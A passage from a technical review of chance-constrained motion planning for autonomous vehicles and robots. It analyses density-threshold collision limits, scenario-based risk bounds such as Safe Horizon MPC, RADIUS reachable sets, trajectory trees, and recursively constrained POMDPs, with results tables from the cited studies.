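f(s) = Σⱼ pⱼ N(s; ŝⱼ, σ)

Here s is a point on the road, pⱼ is the weight of intention j, ŝⱼ is the predicted position under that intention, and σ is the assumed spread. The function f(s) is a Gaussian mixture. The ego vehicle must stay out of the region where f(s) is at least p_ε, which is 0.01 in the simulations.

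If the regions for two intentions merge into an irregular shape, the planner replaces that shape with the smallest ellipse that encloses it. Otherwise it uses a separate ellipse for each intention. It then enlarges every ellipse by the size of the ego vehicle, which it represents as four discs.

The optimiser looks for a trajectory that makes good progress along a reference path without straying far from it or moving abruptly. The trajectory must fit the car's steering geometry, stay within the road edges and the limits on speed and acceleration, and avoid every ellipse at every step. The optimiser extends a planner that Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues designed in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* to correct a human driver's unsafe inputs.

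The ego vehicle carries out the first action, and the planner passes the whole trajectory back to the POMDP solver. In the next cycle, the solver treats that trajectory as the ego vehicle's future motion and predicts how the other drivers will respond. The first cycle has no earlier plan, so the solver assumes the ego vehicle keeps its speed.

This feedback lets the planner account for interaction without searching over both cars' actions at once, but it can also make a plan self-confirming. If the last plan was to pull out in front of an oncoming car, the solver predicts that its driver will brake, and the optimiser then finds room to pull out. If the last plan was to wait, the solver predicts that the driver will carry on, and the optimiser finds no room. The optimiser cannot compare these two outcomes because it holds the predictions fixed while it plans.

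### Why the limit is on density

Zhou and colleagues describe p_ε as the maximum permitted probability of a collision and give 0.1% as an example. But in their formula they compare p_ε with f(s), a density in probability per square metre, which must be integrated over an area to give a probability. The effect of a threshold of 0.01 therefore depends on the unit of length. If the planner measured positions in centimetres, every density would be 10,000 times smaller and the same threshold would forbid almost nothing.

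The formula for the earlier planner supports this reading. Schwarting and colleagues give the half-length of the ellipse along one axis as

a = σₐ · √(−2 ln(2π σₐ σ_b p_ε))

where σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations along the two axes. This is exactly the distance at which a Gaussian density falls to p_ε. The code behind either planner may scale the threshold in some way that the papers do not mention, so the following calculations apply only to the formula as printed.

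A car 4.4 m long and 1.8 m wide has a footprint of about 8 m². The constraint keeps the density below 0.01 throughout this footprint, so the probability that the other car's centre lies there can reach about 8 × 0.01, or 8%, at a single step. The collision probability can be higher because the other car's body extends beyond its centre, and the risk over all 50 steps can be higher still.

The forbidden region can also vanish. A round Gaussian has its peak density, 1/(2πσ²), at the predicted position. With a standard deviation of 4 m the peak is 0.00995, just below the threshold, so the optimiser may plan a path straight through the other car's most likely position. If both cars are 4.4 m by 1.8 m and parallel, the probability that they would overlap there is about 25%.

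Unlikely intentions disappear much sooner, because the weight of an intention scales down its peak. With a standard deviation of 1 m, an isolated intention creates a forbidden region only if its weight is at least 6.3%. If a driver has a 6% chance of going straight, the planner may ignore that possibility and put the ego vehicle in the way. The resulting collision risk is nearly 6%, about 60 times the limit that Huang and colleagues used. (Two unlikely intentions that put the car in the same place can still create a forbidden region together.)

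The following table applies the printed rule to a side-on conflict, where the other car's front points at the ego vehicle's side. Distances are measured from that side to the other car's expected centre and assume the intention is certain. The last column gives the distance at which the probability of overlap would be 1%.

| Standard deviation | Lowest weight that creates a forbidden region | Distance under the printed rule | Printed rule plus half the other car's length | Distance for a true 1% limit |
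|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.6% | 1.4 m | 3.6 m | 3.4 m |
| 1 m | 6.3% | 2.4 m | 4.6 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 m | 25% | 3.3 m | 5.5 m | 6.8 m |
| 3 m | 57% | 3.2 m | 5.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 4 m | No region at any weight | No limit | No limit | 10.6 m |

When the other car's position has a standard deviation of 1 m, the printed rule leaves only about 15 cm between the ego vehicle's side and the other car's expected front bumper. The formula enlarges the ellipse by the ego vehicle's size but not the other car's. Schwarting and colleagues did add the other car's shape. With that correction, the rule is about as strict as a true 1% limit when the other car's position is known to within a metre and its intention is certain. This may be why the approach looks reasonable in simulation.

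The correction is no longer enough at larger standard deviations. A true limit requires more room as uncertainty grows, but the density rule's region starts to shrink once the standard deviation passes about 2.4 m. In the model that Schwarting and colleagues use, uncertainty grows with each step into the future, although they cap its sideways component. The forbidden regions could therefore disappear from the later part of a plan, where predictions are least certain. Zhou and colleagues do not publish their standard deviations, so it is unclear whether this happened in their tests.

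### How a true probability limit differs

To limit the collision probability itself, a planner has to integrate the density over every position where the two vehicles would touch. Du Toit and Burdick's *Probabilistic Collision Checking with Chance Constraints* approximates this integral for small robots by multiplying the density at the robot's position by the robot's area V. A probability limit δ then becomes a density threshold of δ/V.

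Two parallel cars of the size used above touch whenever the centre of one lies within an area of about 32 m² around the centre of the other. For a 1% limit, the shortcut gives a threshold of 0.01/32, or about 0.0003 per square metre, roughly 30 times lower than the one used in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues cite Du Toit and Burdick for their uncertainty ellipses, but their own formula has no area term.

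Dividing by the area is still too crude for most traffic. Du Toit and Burdick compared this approximation with the exact probability and accepted it only when the spread, measured as the square root of the covariance determinant, was more than 1.3 times the robot's area. For an area of 32 m², that means a standard deviation above 6.4 m. In their tests, the approximation made the forbidden region slightly too small, and the error grew with the size of the robot.

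Random sampling approaches the exact probability as the number of samples grows, but it is slow. Du Toit and Burdick calculate that estimating a 1% collision probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples. On their computer, 10,000 samples took 4.56 milliseconds. At that speed, checking one candidate trajectory against four cars at 50 steps would take 0.9 seconds, and an optimiser has to check many candidates.

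In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with sampling, which is that its estimates fluctuate. A trajectory close to the limit may therefore pass one check and fail the next, and the optimiser may have difficulty converging. Instead of sampling, they cover both vehicles with circles and integrate over the other car's position and heading. Since the circles cover slightly more than the real vehicles, the result is never below the true probability for the assumed distribution.

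*RACP*, a later planner by Mustafa, Jarne Ornia, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2024), does integrate the density. It represents the ego vehicle by two discs and computes the probability that the other car's centre lies within a collision distance of each. It then multiplies this probability by the severity of the crash, which depends on the vehicles' masses and speeds. The threshold limits this product, so the planner may accept some chance of a slow collision but reject the same chance of a fast one.

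Even a correct limit on the whole mixture may fail to protect against an unlikely intention. If a driver has a 0.5% chance of turning, a plan that would certainly hit the turning car adds only 0.5 percentage points to the collision probability and can still meet a 1% limit. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a stricter rule that applies the limit separately under each predicted behaviour. If the collision probability is at most 1% under every behaviour, the weighted average is also at most 1%, even if the particle filter has the weights wrong. However, a very unlikely behaviour then restricts the car as much as a certain one.

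Planning with mixtures and true chance constraints is possible but requires further approximations. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives a method for vehicles with linear dynamics and obstacles with flat sides. The method also allows for error in estimating the mixture from a limited number of samples, and the paper tests it with driving datasets.

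### What the simulations measured

Zhou and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated T-junction with five vehicles, including the ego vehicle. The plan covered five seconds in 50 steps. The ego vehicle could drive at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h) and brake at 2 m/s², so it could stop from full speed in two seconds and 4 m. These conditions are gentle because the car could usually stop well within its planning horizon.

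In the run described in detail, the ego vehicle starts with the belief that each of the other cars is equally likely to go straight or turn, so it slows down and waits. Once the intentions of the first two cars are fairly clear, it moves forward. It then holds its speed because the fourth car might go straight. When that car stops to give way, the belief that it is stopping rises, and the ego vehicle accelerates and completes the turn.

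In more than 20 random simulations on a laptop, one cycle of prediction and planning took 0.42 seconds on average, according to a conference poster about the planner by Zhou and colleagues. The POMDP solver took 0.33 seconds of that, or about 78%, while the optimiser alone could run almost ten times a second. Because prediction and planning are parallel processes, the optimiser could keep running while the solver works, but its predictions would then be about a third of a second old. A car at the solver's maximum speed of 6 m/s travels 2 m in that time.

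For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the optimiser without the POMDP solver, assuming that each car would keep a constant speed under each intention.

| Planner | Average clearance | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP prediction and optimiser | 7.11 | 3.05 |
| Optimiser with constant-speed prediction | 6.97 | 2.88 |

Zhou and colleagues give no units for their clearance figures, which are presumably in metres. Predicting behaviour raised the minimum clearance by 6% and the average by 2%. They conclude that accounting for interaction keeps the car at a safer distance, but also observe that the constant-speed version performs well. Since they report neither the number of runs nor the spread of the results, the difference could be due to chance.

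The other cars followed fixed policies, according to the paper. If this means they did not respond to the ego vehicle, the tests could not show the main benefit of predicting responses.

Zhou and colleagues do not report a collision rate, so their tests cannot show whether the threshold of 0.01 keeps the collision probability below 1%. There is slightly more evidence for the earlier planner, which Schwarting and colleagues ran without a collision in 50 random left-turn and merging scenarios with deliberately unsafe human inputs, but 50 runs are too few to establish a low collision rate.

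### One trajectory instead of a policy

This planner uses the POMDP only to choose actions for the other cars. The ego vehicle's plan is a fixed sequence of steering and acceleration commands, which must avoid the ellipses for every intention for the full five seconds. A policy could instead branch once it is clear, probably after a second or two, whether the other driver is stopping.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 4 m/s and has 8 m left before it enters an oncoming car's path. The oncoming driver will probably stop but may carry on. A single trajectory that is safe in both cases has to stop within 8 m, and the smoothest way is to brake immediately at 1 m/s². A branching plan can hold 4 m/s for one second, which leaves 4 m, just enough to stop by braking at 2 m/s². It then brakes or continues, depending on what the driver has done.

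Re-planning recovers part of this loss, because the car drops the rest of its braking plan as soon as the belief changes. But it has already slowed down by then, and its next plan again ignores what it will learn later. The density rule makes the loss look smaller, because the planner ignores intentions with low weights. The car can then drive faster than it could on a single trajectory that guarded against every intention, but it takes more risk.

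One remedy is to keep the optimiser and give it a tree of trajectories. In *RACP*, all branches share a short first segment that must be safe under every intention, after which each branch only has to be safe under its own. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, measured the benefit with a simulated car driving past pedestrians who might step into the road. The branches of their tree share the first second, then split into one for each possible outcome, up to a five-second horizon. The cost function weights each branch by its probability, but the safety constraints apply in full to every branch, however unlikely.

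They compared the tree with a single trajectory, planned so that the car would stop for every pedestrian whose intention was uncertain, and with an ideal planner that was given in advance which pedestrians would cross. Lower costs mean less braking and accelerating and a speed closer to the desired one.

| Pedestrians per km | Share crossing | Planner | Average cost | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
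| 20 | 5% | Single trajectory | 65.9 | 7.8 m/s |
| 20 | 5% | Tree with two branches | 30.8 | 10.7 m/s |
| 20 | 5% | Perfect knowledge | 15.5 | 12.6 m/s |
| 80 | 25% | Single trajectory | 127.6 | 2.86 m/s |
| 80 | 25% | Tree with five branches | 115.7 | 3.92 m/s |
| 80 | 25% | Perfect knowledge | 115.2 | 4.24 m/s |

The tree more than halved the cost when few pedestrians crossed, but helped much less when many did, because the car often had to stop anyway. Planning took about 6 milliseconds with two branches and about 20 with five, so planning for future observations need not be slow if there are few possible outcomes.

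Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner never acts to gain information because its tree, like the QMDP heuristic, treats all uncertainty as resolved after the first stage. The planner also assumes that the car's behaviour does not affect what pedestrians do, although a pedestrian may be more likely to cross when the car slows down. Zhou and colleagues' feedback loop accounts for that kind of response, at least for the plan from the previous cycle, so each approach handles something the other misses.

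Another remedy is to let the POMDP choose the ego vehicle's own behaviour before an optimiser refines the path. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024) do this in *BoT-Drive* with three high-level actions: follow the lane, change left or change right. The search branches on future observations, and the optimiser then tests candidate trajectories against a range of sampled futures. The researchers used 100 traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, each lasting 40 seconds, to compare four planners that account for uncertainty.

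| Planner | Collision rate | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation under uncertainty | 10% | 36.5 s |
| Choice among policies, without future observations | 1.9% | 42.4 s |
| POMDP policy with future observations | 1.8% | 41.4 s |
| *BoT-Drive* | 0% | 41.4 s |

Of the two planners that choose only high-level behaviour, the one that plans for future observations saved about a second but had nearly the same collision rate. Adding the optimiser to a POMDP policy made a larger difference, and the collision rate rose to 1% when Jin and colleagues stopped making the optimiser focus on the most critical futures. However, *BoT-Drive* penalises collisions in the reward and sets no limit on their probability.

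## Limiting the collision probability of a whole trajectory by sampling

Zhou and colleagues checked each of the 50 steps in a plan separately. Safe Horizon MPC, a planner from Delft University of Technology, instead limits the probability that the vehicle hits anyone at any point in the plan. In *Scenario-based motion planning with bounded probability of collision*, De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2025) test it mainly on a small simulated robot among pedestrians, with a limit of 5% over four seconds. That is 50 times the limit Huang and colleagues used for their left turn, and the method needs a lot of computation at much lower limits.

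### Why separate limits misjudge the risk

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian behaves in a way that causes a collision at every one. Otherwise, there is no collision. The joint risk is 1%, but a planner that uses Boole's inequality adds up the risks of the steps and gets an upper bound of 20%. If its joint limit is 5%, it rejects the plan, even though the actual risk is a fifth of the limit.

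A planner that applies the trajectory's limit to every step, without dividing it among the steps, can allow too much risk overall. A limit of 1% at each of 20 steps permits a collision probability of up to 20% over the whole trajectory.

A planner with separate limits must also divide the allowed risk among obstacles. To keep the collision probability within 5% over 20 steps with eight pedestrians, it has to divide 5% by 160, which leaves about 0.03% for each pedestrian at each step. Shorter time steps add more terms to the sum of the separate probabilities, and De Groot and colleagues point out that this sum grows without bound as the number of steps increases, whatever the real risk.

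### Planning against sampled futures

Safe Horizon MPC uses scenario optimisation instead of computing the joint probability. It draws many possible futures from the prediction model, each with a path for every pedestrian over the full four seconds, and looks for the best trajectory that avoids collisions in all of them. A future that would cause a collision at all 20 steps counts only once.

The planner then needs to know how likely its trajectory is to fail in a future it has not drawn. Most of the drawn futures have no effect on the trajectory, because the pedestrians in them stay out of the way. The few that do shape it form the support: planning against them alone would give the same trajectory. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, showed how to bound the risk once the solution and its support are known. With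 S futures, of which n form the support, the risk is at most

ε(n) = 1 − [ β / (S · C(S, n)) ]^(1/(S−n))

with confidence 1 − β, where C(S, n) is the number of ways to choose n futures out of S.

To derive the formula, we first consider a plan made against only n of the futures, picked in advance. The other S − n futures are then a fair test of the plan, and a plan with a risk above ε passes it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(S−n). But the planner does not pick the n futures in advance, and any of the C(S, n) sets of n futures might turn out to be the support. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of these sets produces a risky plan that passes is at most C(S, n) · (1 − ε)^(S−n). Setting this bound equal to β/S, which divides β equally among the S possible values of n, from 0 to S − 1, and solving for ε gives the formula.

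De Groot and colleagues sample 1,351 futures and use a confidence of 99%. The bound on the collision probability is then 1.9% for a support of two, 3.1% for five, 5.0% for ten and 8.2% for twenty.

A confidence of 99% means that in up to 1% of cases, the drawn futures may be so unrepresentative that the plan's risk exceeds the bound. At 20 plans a second, that could mean one such plan every five seconds on average. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra futures, because the number required depends on β only through its logarithm. About 1,560 futures would give a confidence of 99.9999%.

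The bound is looser than necessary. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter one from later work, which gives 1.8% instead of 5% for 1,351 futures and a support of ten. However, this tighter bound applies to the optimal solution of the sampled problem, and the Delft planner's solver may stop at a local optimum. For convex problems, which avoid this difficulty, the software toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) computes risk certificates of the same kind.

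### Making it fast enough

The general way to find the support is to remove one future at a time and solve the problem again, which would take 1,351 extra optimisations per plan. De Groot and colleagues use a solver that replaces the difficult problem with a series of convex ones. In a convex problem, only the constraints that the solution touches can affect it, so they count every future whose constraint the trajectory touches in any problem in the series. This count may be larger than the support but never smaller, so the bound stays valid.

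The planner also has to choose the number of futures before it knows the support. De Groot and colleagues ran the planner many times, recorded the supports and set a maximum of ten. If a plan's support exceeds ten, or no trajectory avoids all the futures, the robot slows down.

The planner is fast mainly because it discards constraints. For each sampled pedestrian position, it draws a straight line that the robot must not cross. Most of these lines lie behind others, so the planner can drop them. In one example, 11 constraints on average remained from 10,816 samples. The pruning takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

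### What the experiments measured

In the main simulation, each planner steered a robot past eight pedestrians in 100 runs. The pedestrians moved at a constant velocity with Gaussian noise, and the probabilistic planners were given this exact distribution. To measure the true risk of the plans, de Groot and colleagues tested them against 100,000 newly sampled pedestrian trajectories.

They compared their planner with three others. The deterministic planner avoids only the pedestrians' mean predicted positions. CC-MPC limits the collision probability separately for each step and pedestrian, using limits computed from the Gaussian distribution. S-MPCC, which de Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021) presented in *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, also samples but sets a separate limit for each step.

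| Planner | Risk limit | Highest joint risk of any plan | Mean duration | Computation, mean (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None | 99.9% | 10.1 s | 13 ms (76) |
| CC-MPC | 5% per step and pedestrian | 22.6% | 10.3 s | 10 ms (45) |
| CC-MPC | 0.03% per step and pedestrian | 0.19% | 18.4 s | 11 ms (33) |
| S-MPCC | 5% per step | 0.49% | 15.6 s | 47 ms (137) |
| S-MPCC | 0.25% per step | 0.02% | 19.2 s | 83 ms (286) |
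| Safe Horizon MPC | 5% joint | 0.92% | 16.0 s | 27 ms (66) |

Only Safe Horizon MPC and the two versions with divided limits guarantee a joint risk of at most 5%. Of these three, Safe Horizon MPC was the fastest by more than two seconds. S-MPCC with an undivided limit was slightly faster and had a lower measured risk, but it guarantees nothing about the whole plan. It was cautious because it draws far more samples than it needs.

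Safe Horizon MPC took less than a fifth of the risk it was allowed. This is partly because it rejects any trajectory that collides in even one of the 1,351 sampled futures, whereas a plan with a 5% risk would collide in about 68 of them. It is also because the sample size allows for a support of ten, which only two of 33,564 plans reached. De Groot and colleagues mention a newer Monte Carlo method that is less cautious but about ten times slower.

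The deterministic planner collided 102 times, and the others never collided. Even the version of CC-MPC whose riskiest plan had a 22.6% chance of a collision had none, and it finished almost six seconds sooner than Safe Horizon MPC. The robot re-planned 20 times a second, so it could steer away from most risks before reaching them. In this test, limiting the joint risk of each plan slowed the robot without measurably improving safety, though 100 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of up to 3%.

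Sampling had a clearer advantage when pedestrians could also turn and cross the robot's path. The predictions then had 21 possible modes for each pedestrian. CC-MPC with the divided limit needed 106 ms per plan and took 18.8 seconds to finish. Safe Horizon MPC still needed only 27 ms and took 16.3 seconds, with a highest joint risk of 1.07%.

De Groot and colleagues also ran the planner on a real robot with up to three people in a 7 by 9 metre space, and saw no collisions. With three people, the support exceeded its limit 30 times and the robot slowed down. In the CARLA simulator, they applied the planner to a car among pedestrians, but they describe only two cases and give no collision rate. Computation there took 88 ms on average but up to 135 ms, and the maximum is longer than the 100 ms between plans.

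### When the samples come from the wrong distribution

The risk bound holds for a distribution of any shape, but only if the real future comes from the same distribution as the samples. If a predictor assigns almost no probability to a pedestrian turning round, almost none of the 1,351 sampled futures will include this, and the certified risk will still be 5%.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* measures this kind of error with a different planner, in a simulated corridor full of pedestrians. In the densest crowd, a robot made overconfident about both its own position and the pedestrians' paths estimated an average collision risk of 0.09% per step, but it was within collision distance of someone in 4.8% of steps.

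Exaggerating the uncertainty is not a reliable remedy. When the robot overstated the uncertainty of the pedestrians' paths but understated that of its own position, it drove slowly and completed 95% of runs. When it overstated both, it drove faster and completed only 67%. Its estimated risk had fallen from 1.59% to 0.76% because the probability was spread so widely that little remained at any one place. The density rule of Zhou and colleagues has a similar weakness.

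De Groot and colleagues suggest replacing the model's samples with recordings of real pedestrians. Planners can also depend less on the model by using conformal margins, which they derive from measured prediction errors.

### Certifying a risk limit with precomputed reachable sets

*RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) certifies a risk limit for a car without sampling. Before the drive, the method computes reachable sets, which are the areas that the car could occupy in each short time interval of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or left turn, allowing for steering and modelling errors. During the drive, the planner enlarges these sets by the size of the obstacles and integrates each obstacle's predicted position density over them.

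To do this quickly, the planner covers each area with small triangles and replaces the density in each triangle with a quadratic function that is at least as high everywhere. This function can be integrated exactly, so the result is never below the true probability for the predicted distribution. Unlike the Delft bound, this bound needs no confidence level. It also covers whole time intervals, whereas Safe Horizon MPC checks only moments 0.2 seconds apart. Every plan ends with braking to a stop, which the car does if it finds no new plan in time.

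However, RADIUS adds up the risks over all obstacles and time intervals, so it counts one lasting conflict many times, as in the 20-step example. Liu and colleagues' left-turn test shows how cautious the complete method is. They simulated 100 junctions ten times each, with one plan per run, so the crash rate directly measures a plan's risk.

| Risk limit | Crash rate | Mean time to complete the turn |
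|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

The crash rate stayed below a tenth of the limit throughout. A user who wanted a real risk of about 1% would have had to set the limit to nearly 20%, and could have known this only from the tests.

Liu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 drives along a kilometre of busy highway with a 5% limit. RADIUS finished 80.3% of them, crashed in 0.8% and stopped in the remaining 18.9%. A deterministic planner, which avoided nearly every position the other cars might occupy, never crashed but finished only 61%. The researchers count a stop as safe because a stopped car is not at fault if another car hits it, which is a lenient standard on a highway.

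They conclude that the car keeps its risk at or below the limit "for all time". This is true for each plan, but not for the whole drive. Ten independent manoeuvres that each carried the full 5% risk would have a combined risk of about 40%.

### Why very small limits need many samples

An event with a probability of 0.1% is missing from a sample of 1,351 futures about a quarter of the time, and the planner may then choose a trajectory that would certainly crash if the event happened. The number of futures must therefore grow at least in inverse proportion to the collision probability limit. The following table gives the number of futures calculated from each of the two bounds, for a support of ten and a confidence of 99%.

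| Joint risk limit | Futures, bound used by Safe Horizon MPC | Futures, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,351 | about 490 |
| 1% | about 8,900 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | about 118,000 | about 25,000 |

If the plan were chosen without looking at the samples, about 4,600 sampled futures without a collision would be enough to show that its risk is below 0.1%. The method needs more because it uses the same futures both to choose the plan and to test it. De Groot and colleagues warn that computation may become excessive at risk limits of 0.5% or less, though they expect better pruning or a graphics processor to help.

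RADIUS's computing time does not depend on the limit in this way. When Liu and colleagues replaced its formula with 100 random samples per obstacle and time interval, planning took more than three seconds instead of 0.4, and the car completed 60% of lane changes instead of 80%. With so few samples, each one that falls in the car's path adds a percentage point to the estimated risk, so six exceed a 5% limit. But the formula also has difficulty with small limits, because in random tests it overestimated the collision probability for a single obstacle and interval by about 0.7 percentage points on average. An error of that size would by itself exceed a 0.1% limit, although the error is probably smaller when the obstacle is far away.

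### One trajectory against fixed futures

Like the planner of Zhou and colleagues, Safe Horizon MPC plans a single trajectory that has to avoid collisions in every sampled future. In the simulation with crossing pedestrians, each person had a 2.5% chance per step of starting to cross, or about 40% over the whole plan. The trajectory therefore had to work whether or not a person crossed.

The planner also samples possible futures before it chooses the trajectory. De Groot and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires this, because the probabilities must not depend on the plan. The samples can include pedestrians who avoid one another or the robot's expected path, but they cannot include a driver making room in response to the car starting to merge. If the driver closes the gap in enough of the sampled futures, the planner will not find an acceptable trajectory into it, even if a small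 move towards the gap would have made the driver yield.

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* addresses both problems with a tree of possible futures. The tree branches at a few chosen moments according to what the other driver decides, and the ego vehicle has separate controls on each branch. The probability of each decision depends on the positions and speeds of both vehicles, so the optimiser can account for the ego vehicle's influence on the driver. The tree grows exponentially with the number of branching moments, and the simulations include only one human driver.

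Limiting the risk over such a tree has the same problem as before. The joint version of the constraint limits the expected number of time steps in conflict, so a conflict that lasts three steps counts three times. Another version applies the limit anew after each of the other driver's decisions, which is less strict but allows the risks from successive decisions to add up to more than the limit.

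## The two-tunnel example: how re-planning undoes a risk limit

A planner can meet a limit on average and still break it in a situation its plan covers. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho et al., 2023) shows this with a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. The example limits expected cost, but a limit on collision probability has the same weakness.

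Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, which counts as a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. After setting off towards tunnel A, the rover observes the terrain with 80% accuracy. If it detects rocks, their probability rises to 80%, so continuing has an expected cost of 8. If it detects none, the expected cost is 2.

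The two observations are equally likely, so going through tunnel A in either case has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which just meets the budget, and an expected reward of 12. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues calculate, choosing tunnel B at the start also has an expected cost of 5 but a reward of only 10. The best policy within the budget is therefore to go through tunnel A whatever the rover observes.

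In half of all runs, this policy sends the rover on at an expected cost of 8, even though the rover could still switch to tunnel B and stay within the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. It results from the constraint, not from a solver error. The constraint applies only to the average cost at the start, so the low-cost runs after a good observation offset the high-cost ones after a bad one.

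The right decision after one observation also depends on what would have happened after the other. If tunnel A had an expected cost of 3 instead of 2 after a good observation, the average would be 5.5 and the same policy would exceed the budget. The constraint therefore violates Bellman's principle, because the planner cannot decide what to do after detecting rocks without working out the cost of a case it has already ruled out.

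Suppose the rover detects rocks and plans again with the same budget of 5. The new plan cannot include tunnel A, so the rover switches to tunnel B. This is safer, but the rover only set off towards tunnel A because of an expected reward of 12, which depended on continuing even after a bad observation. In simulation, a planner that re-planned at every step earned 6.12 on average, while choosing tunnel B at the start would have earned 10.

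### The same effect at a junction

Suppose a car's plan must have a collision probability of at most 1%, measured from the start. The car has a 5% chance of meeting a situation where the plan carries a 20% collision risk, and otherwise the plan carries none. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, so the constraint permits the plan. A stricter limit has the same weakness, since even a 0.1% limit permits a 20% risk in a situation that arises once in 200 times.

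Zhitnikov and Indelman trace the problem to averaging over future observations. An ordinary chance constraint limits the total risk but not how unevenly that risk is spread across the situations the car may face. The RAO* example had a mild form of this problem, since the plan could accept a 1.6% risk after one of its two observations despite the 1% limit.

An example with invented numbers shows what re-planning does to such a plan. A car can turn left at a junction without signals or drive on to one with traffic lights, which takes 5 seconds longer. At the junction without signals, there is a 95% chance of a clear road and a 5% chance of dense traffic. Forcing a way through dense traffic has a 20% collision risk, and waiting for a gap takes three minutes. Under a 1% limit, the fastest permitted plan is to turn at the junction without signals and not wait, even if traffic is dense.

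If the car then meets dense traffic, the planner applies the 1% limit again and waits. The car never takes the 20% risk, but its first decision was poor. A 5% chance of a three-minute wait adds an average delay of 9 seconds, which is more than the 5 seconds it would have taken to reach the lights. The planner chose the junction because its travel-time estimate assumed a manoeuvre that it would not carry out.

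Re-planning helps here only because the car can wait. If the car is already halfway across when it meets the 5% case, it may have no option with a risk below 1%.

### Carrying the budget forward

Ho and colleagues propose a recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the budget at every point that a policy can reach. The cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed the original budget ĉ. Equivalently, the planner can keep track of a remaining budget d, which starts at ĉ and changes after every action:

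d(next) = [ d(now) − C(b, a) ] / γ

Here C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under the current belief b, and γ is the discount factor. At every step, the policy's expected cost from then on must be at most d. If the budget is 5, the first action has an expected cost of 1 and γ is 0.95, the remaining budget is (5 − 1) / 0.95 ≈ 4.21. The remainder is divided by γ because a cost one step later counts only 95% as much towards the original budget.

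In the cave, the rover has incurred no cost before its observation, so its budget is still 5 whatever it observes. Going on after detecting rocks has a cost of 8, so it is no longer permitted. The best remaining policy is to choose tunnel B at the start, for a reward of 10. Under the same rule at the junction, the planner would account for the possible three-minute wait from the outset and choose the traffic lights.

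The rule still allows some runs to exceed the budget. A rover that detects no rocks may enter tunnel A with an expected cost of 2, but in 20% of those cases it will hit rocks and incur a cost of 10, twice the budget. Ho and colleagues see their constraint as a compromise between limiting the average cost over all runs and limiting the worst-case cost, which they consider too conservative when the state is hidden.

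The recursive constraint also removes the advantage that random choices can have under an ordinary limit, as at the left turn. Suppose a policy chooses at random between two actions. It must stay within the remaining budget in every later situation that either action can lead to, so each action must be permitted on its own. Always taking the one with the higher expected reward is therefore at least as good as mixing them. Repeating this argument wherever the policy randomises gives a deterministic policy that is just as good.

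The recursion is needed in one step of this proof, to show that an action complies with the budget at the moment of choice if it complies in every situation that follows. If the expected cost after the action is at most (d − C) / γ in every case, then the expected cost including the action is at most C + γ × (d − C) / γ = d, which is the budget at the moment of choice.

A planner that tracks the belief and the remaining budget needs no other information about the past. Bellman's principle then holds again, so a new plan made partway through matches the rest of the old one, though it may differ where options are equally good.

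### What compliance costs

Ho and colleagues compared their solver, ARCS, with a near-optimal solver for ordinary cost budgets. They had that solver either plan once or re-plan at every step with an updated belief and remaining budget. In the following table, a violation means that the remaining budget fell below zero during a run. The tiger problem is the two-door puzzle with a cost budget added, and in the rock problems a rover collects samples of uncertain quality.

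| Problem | Ordinary budget, planned once: reward (violations) | Ordinary budget, re-planned: reward (violations) | ARCS: reward (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| 4 rocks | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| 7 rocks | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| 8 rocks | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
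| Larger cave | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

Updating the budget between plans did not prevent all violations. Re-planning made them rarer in five of the six problems, but they remained in all except the simplified cave, and with four rocks they became more frequent. Each new plan met the remaining budget only on average, so it could again start with an action that would stay within the budget only if the next observation turned out well. A planner has to both pass on the remaining budget and apply the constraint to the later stages of each plan.

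ARCS had no violations, but in every problem it earned less reward than planning once. In the five problems with positive rewards, the loss ranged from 2% (seven rocks) to 39% (eight rocks). In the tiger problem, the reward fell from −1.69 to −5.75. Some of this loss is due to the solver. When Ho and colleagues set the budget so high that it had no effect, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 on the seven-rock problem after 1,000 seconds, while the ordinary solver reached 24.0. ARCS is slower because it has to treat the same belief with different remaining budgets as separate cases. It may also never finish on some problems, because confirming that a policy is admissible can require an infinitely deep search.

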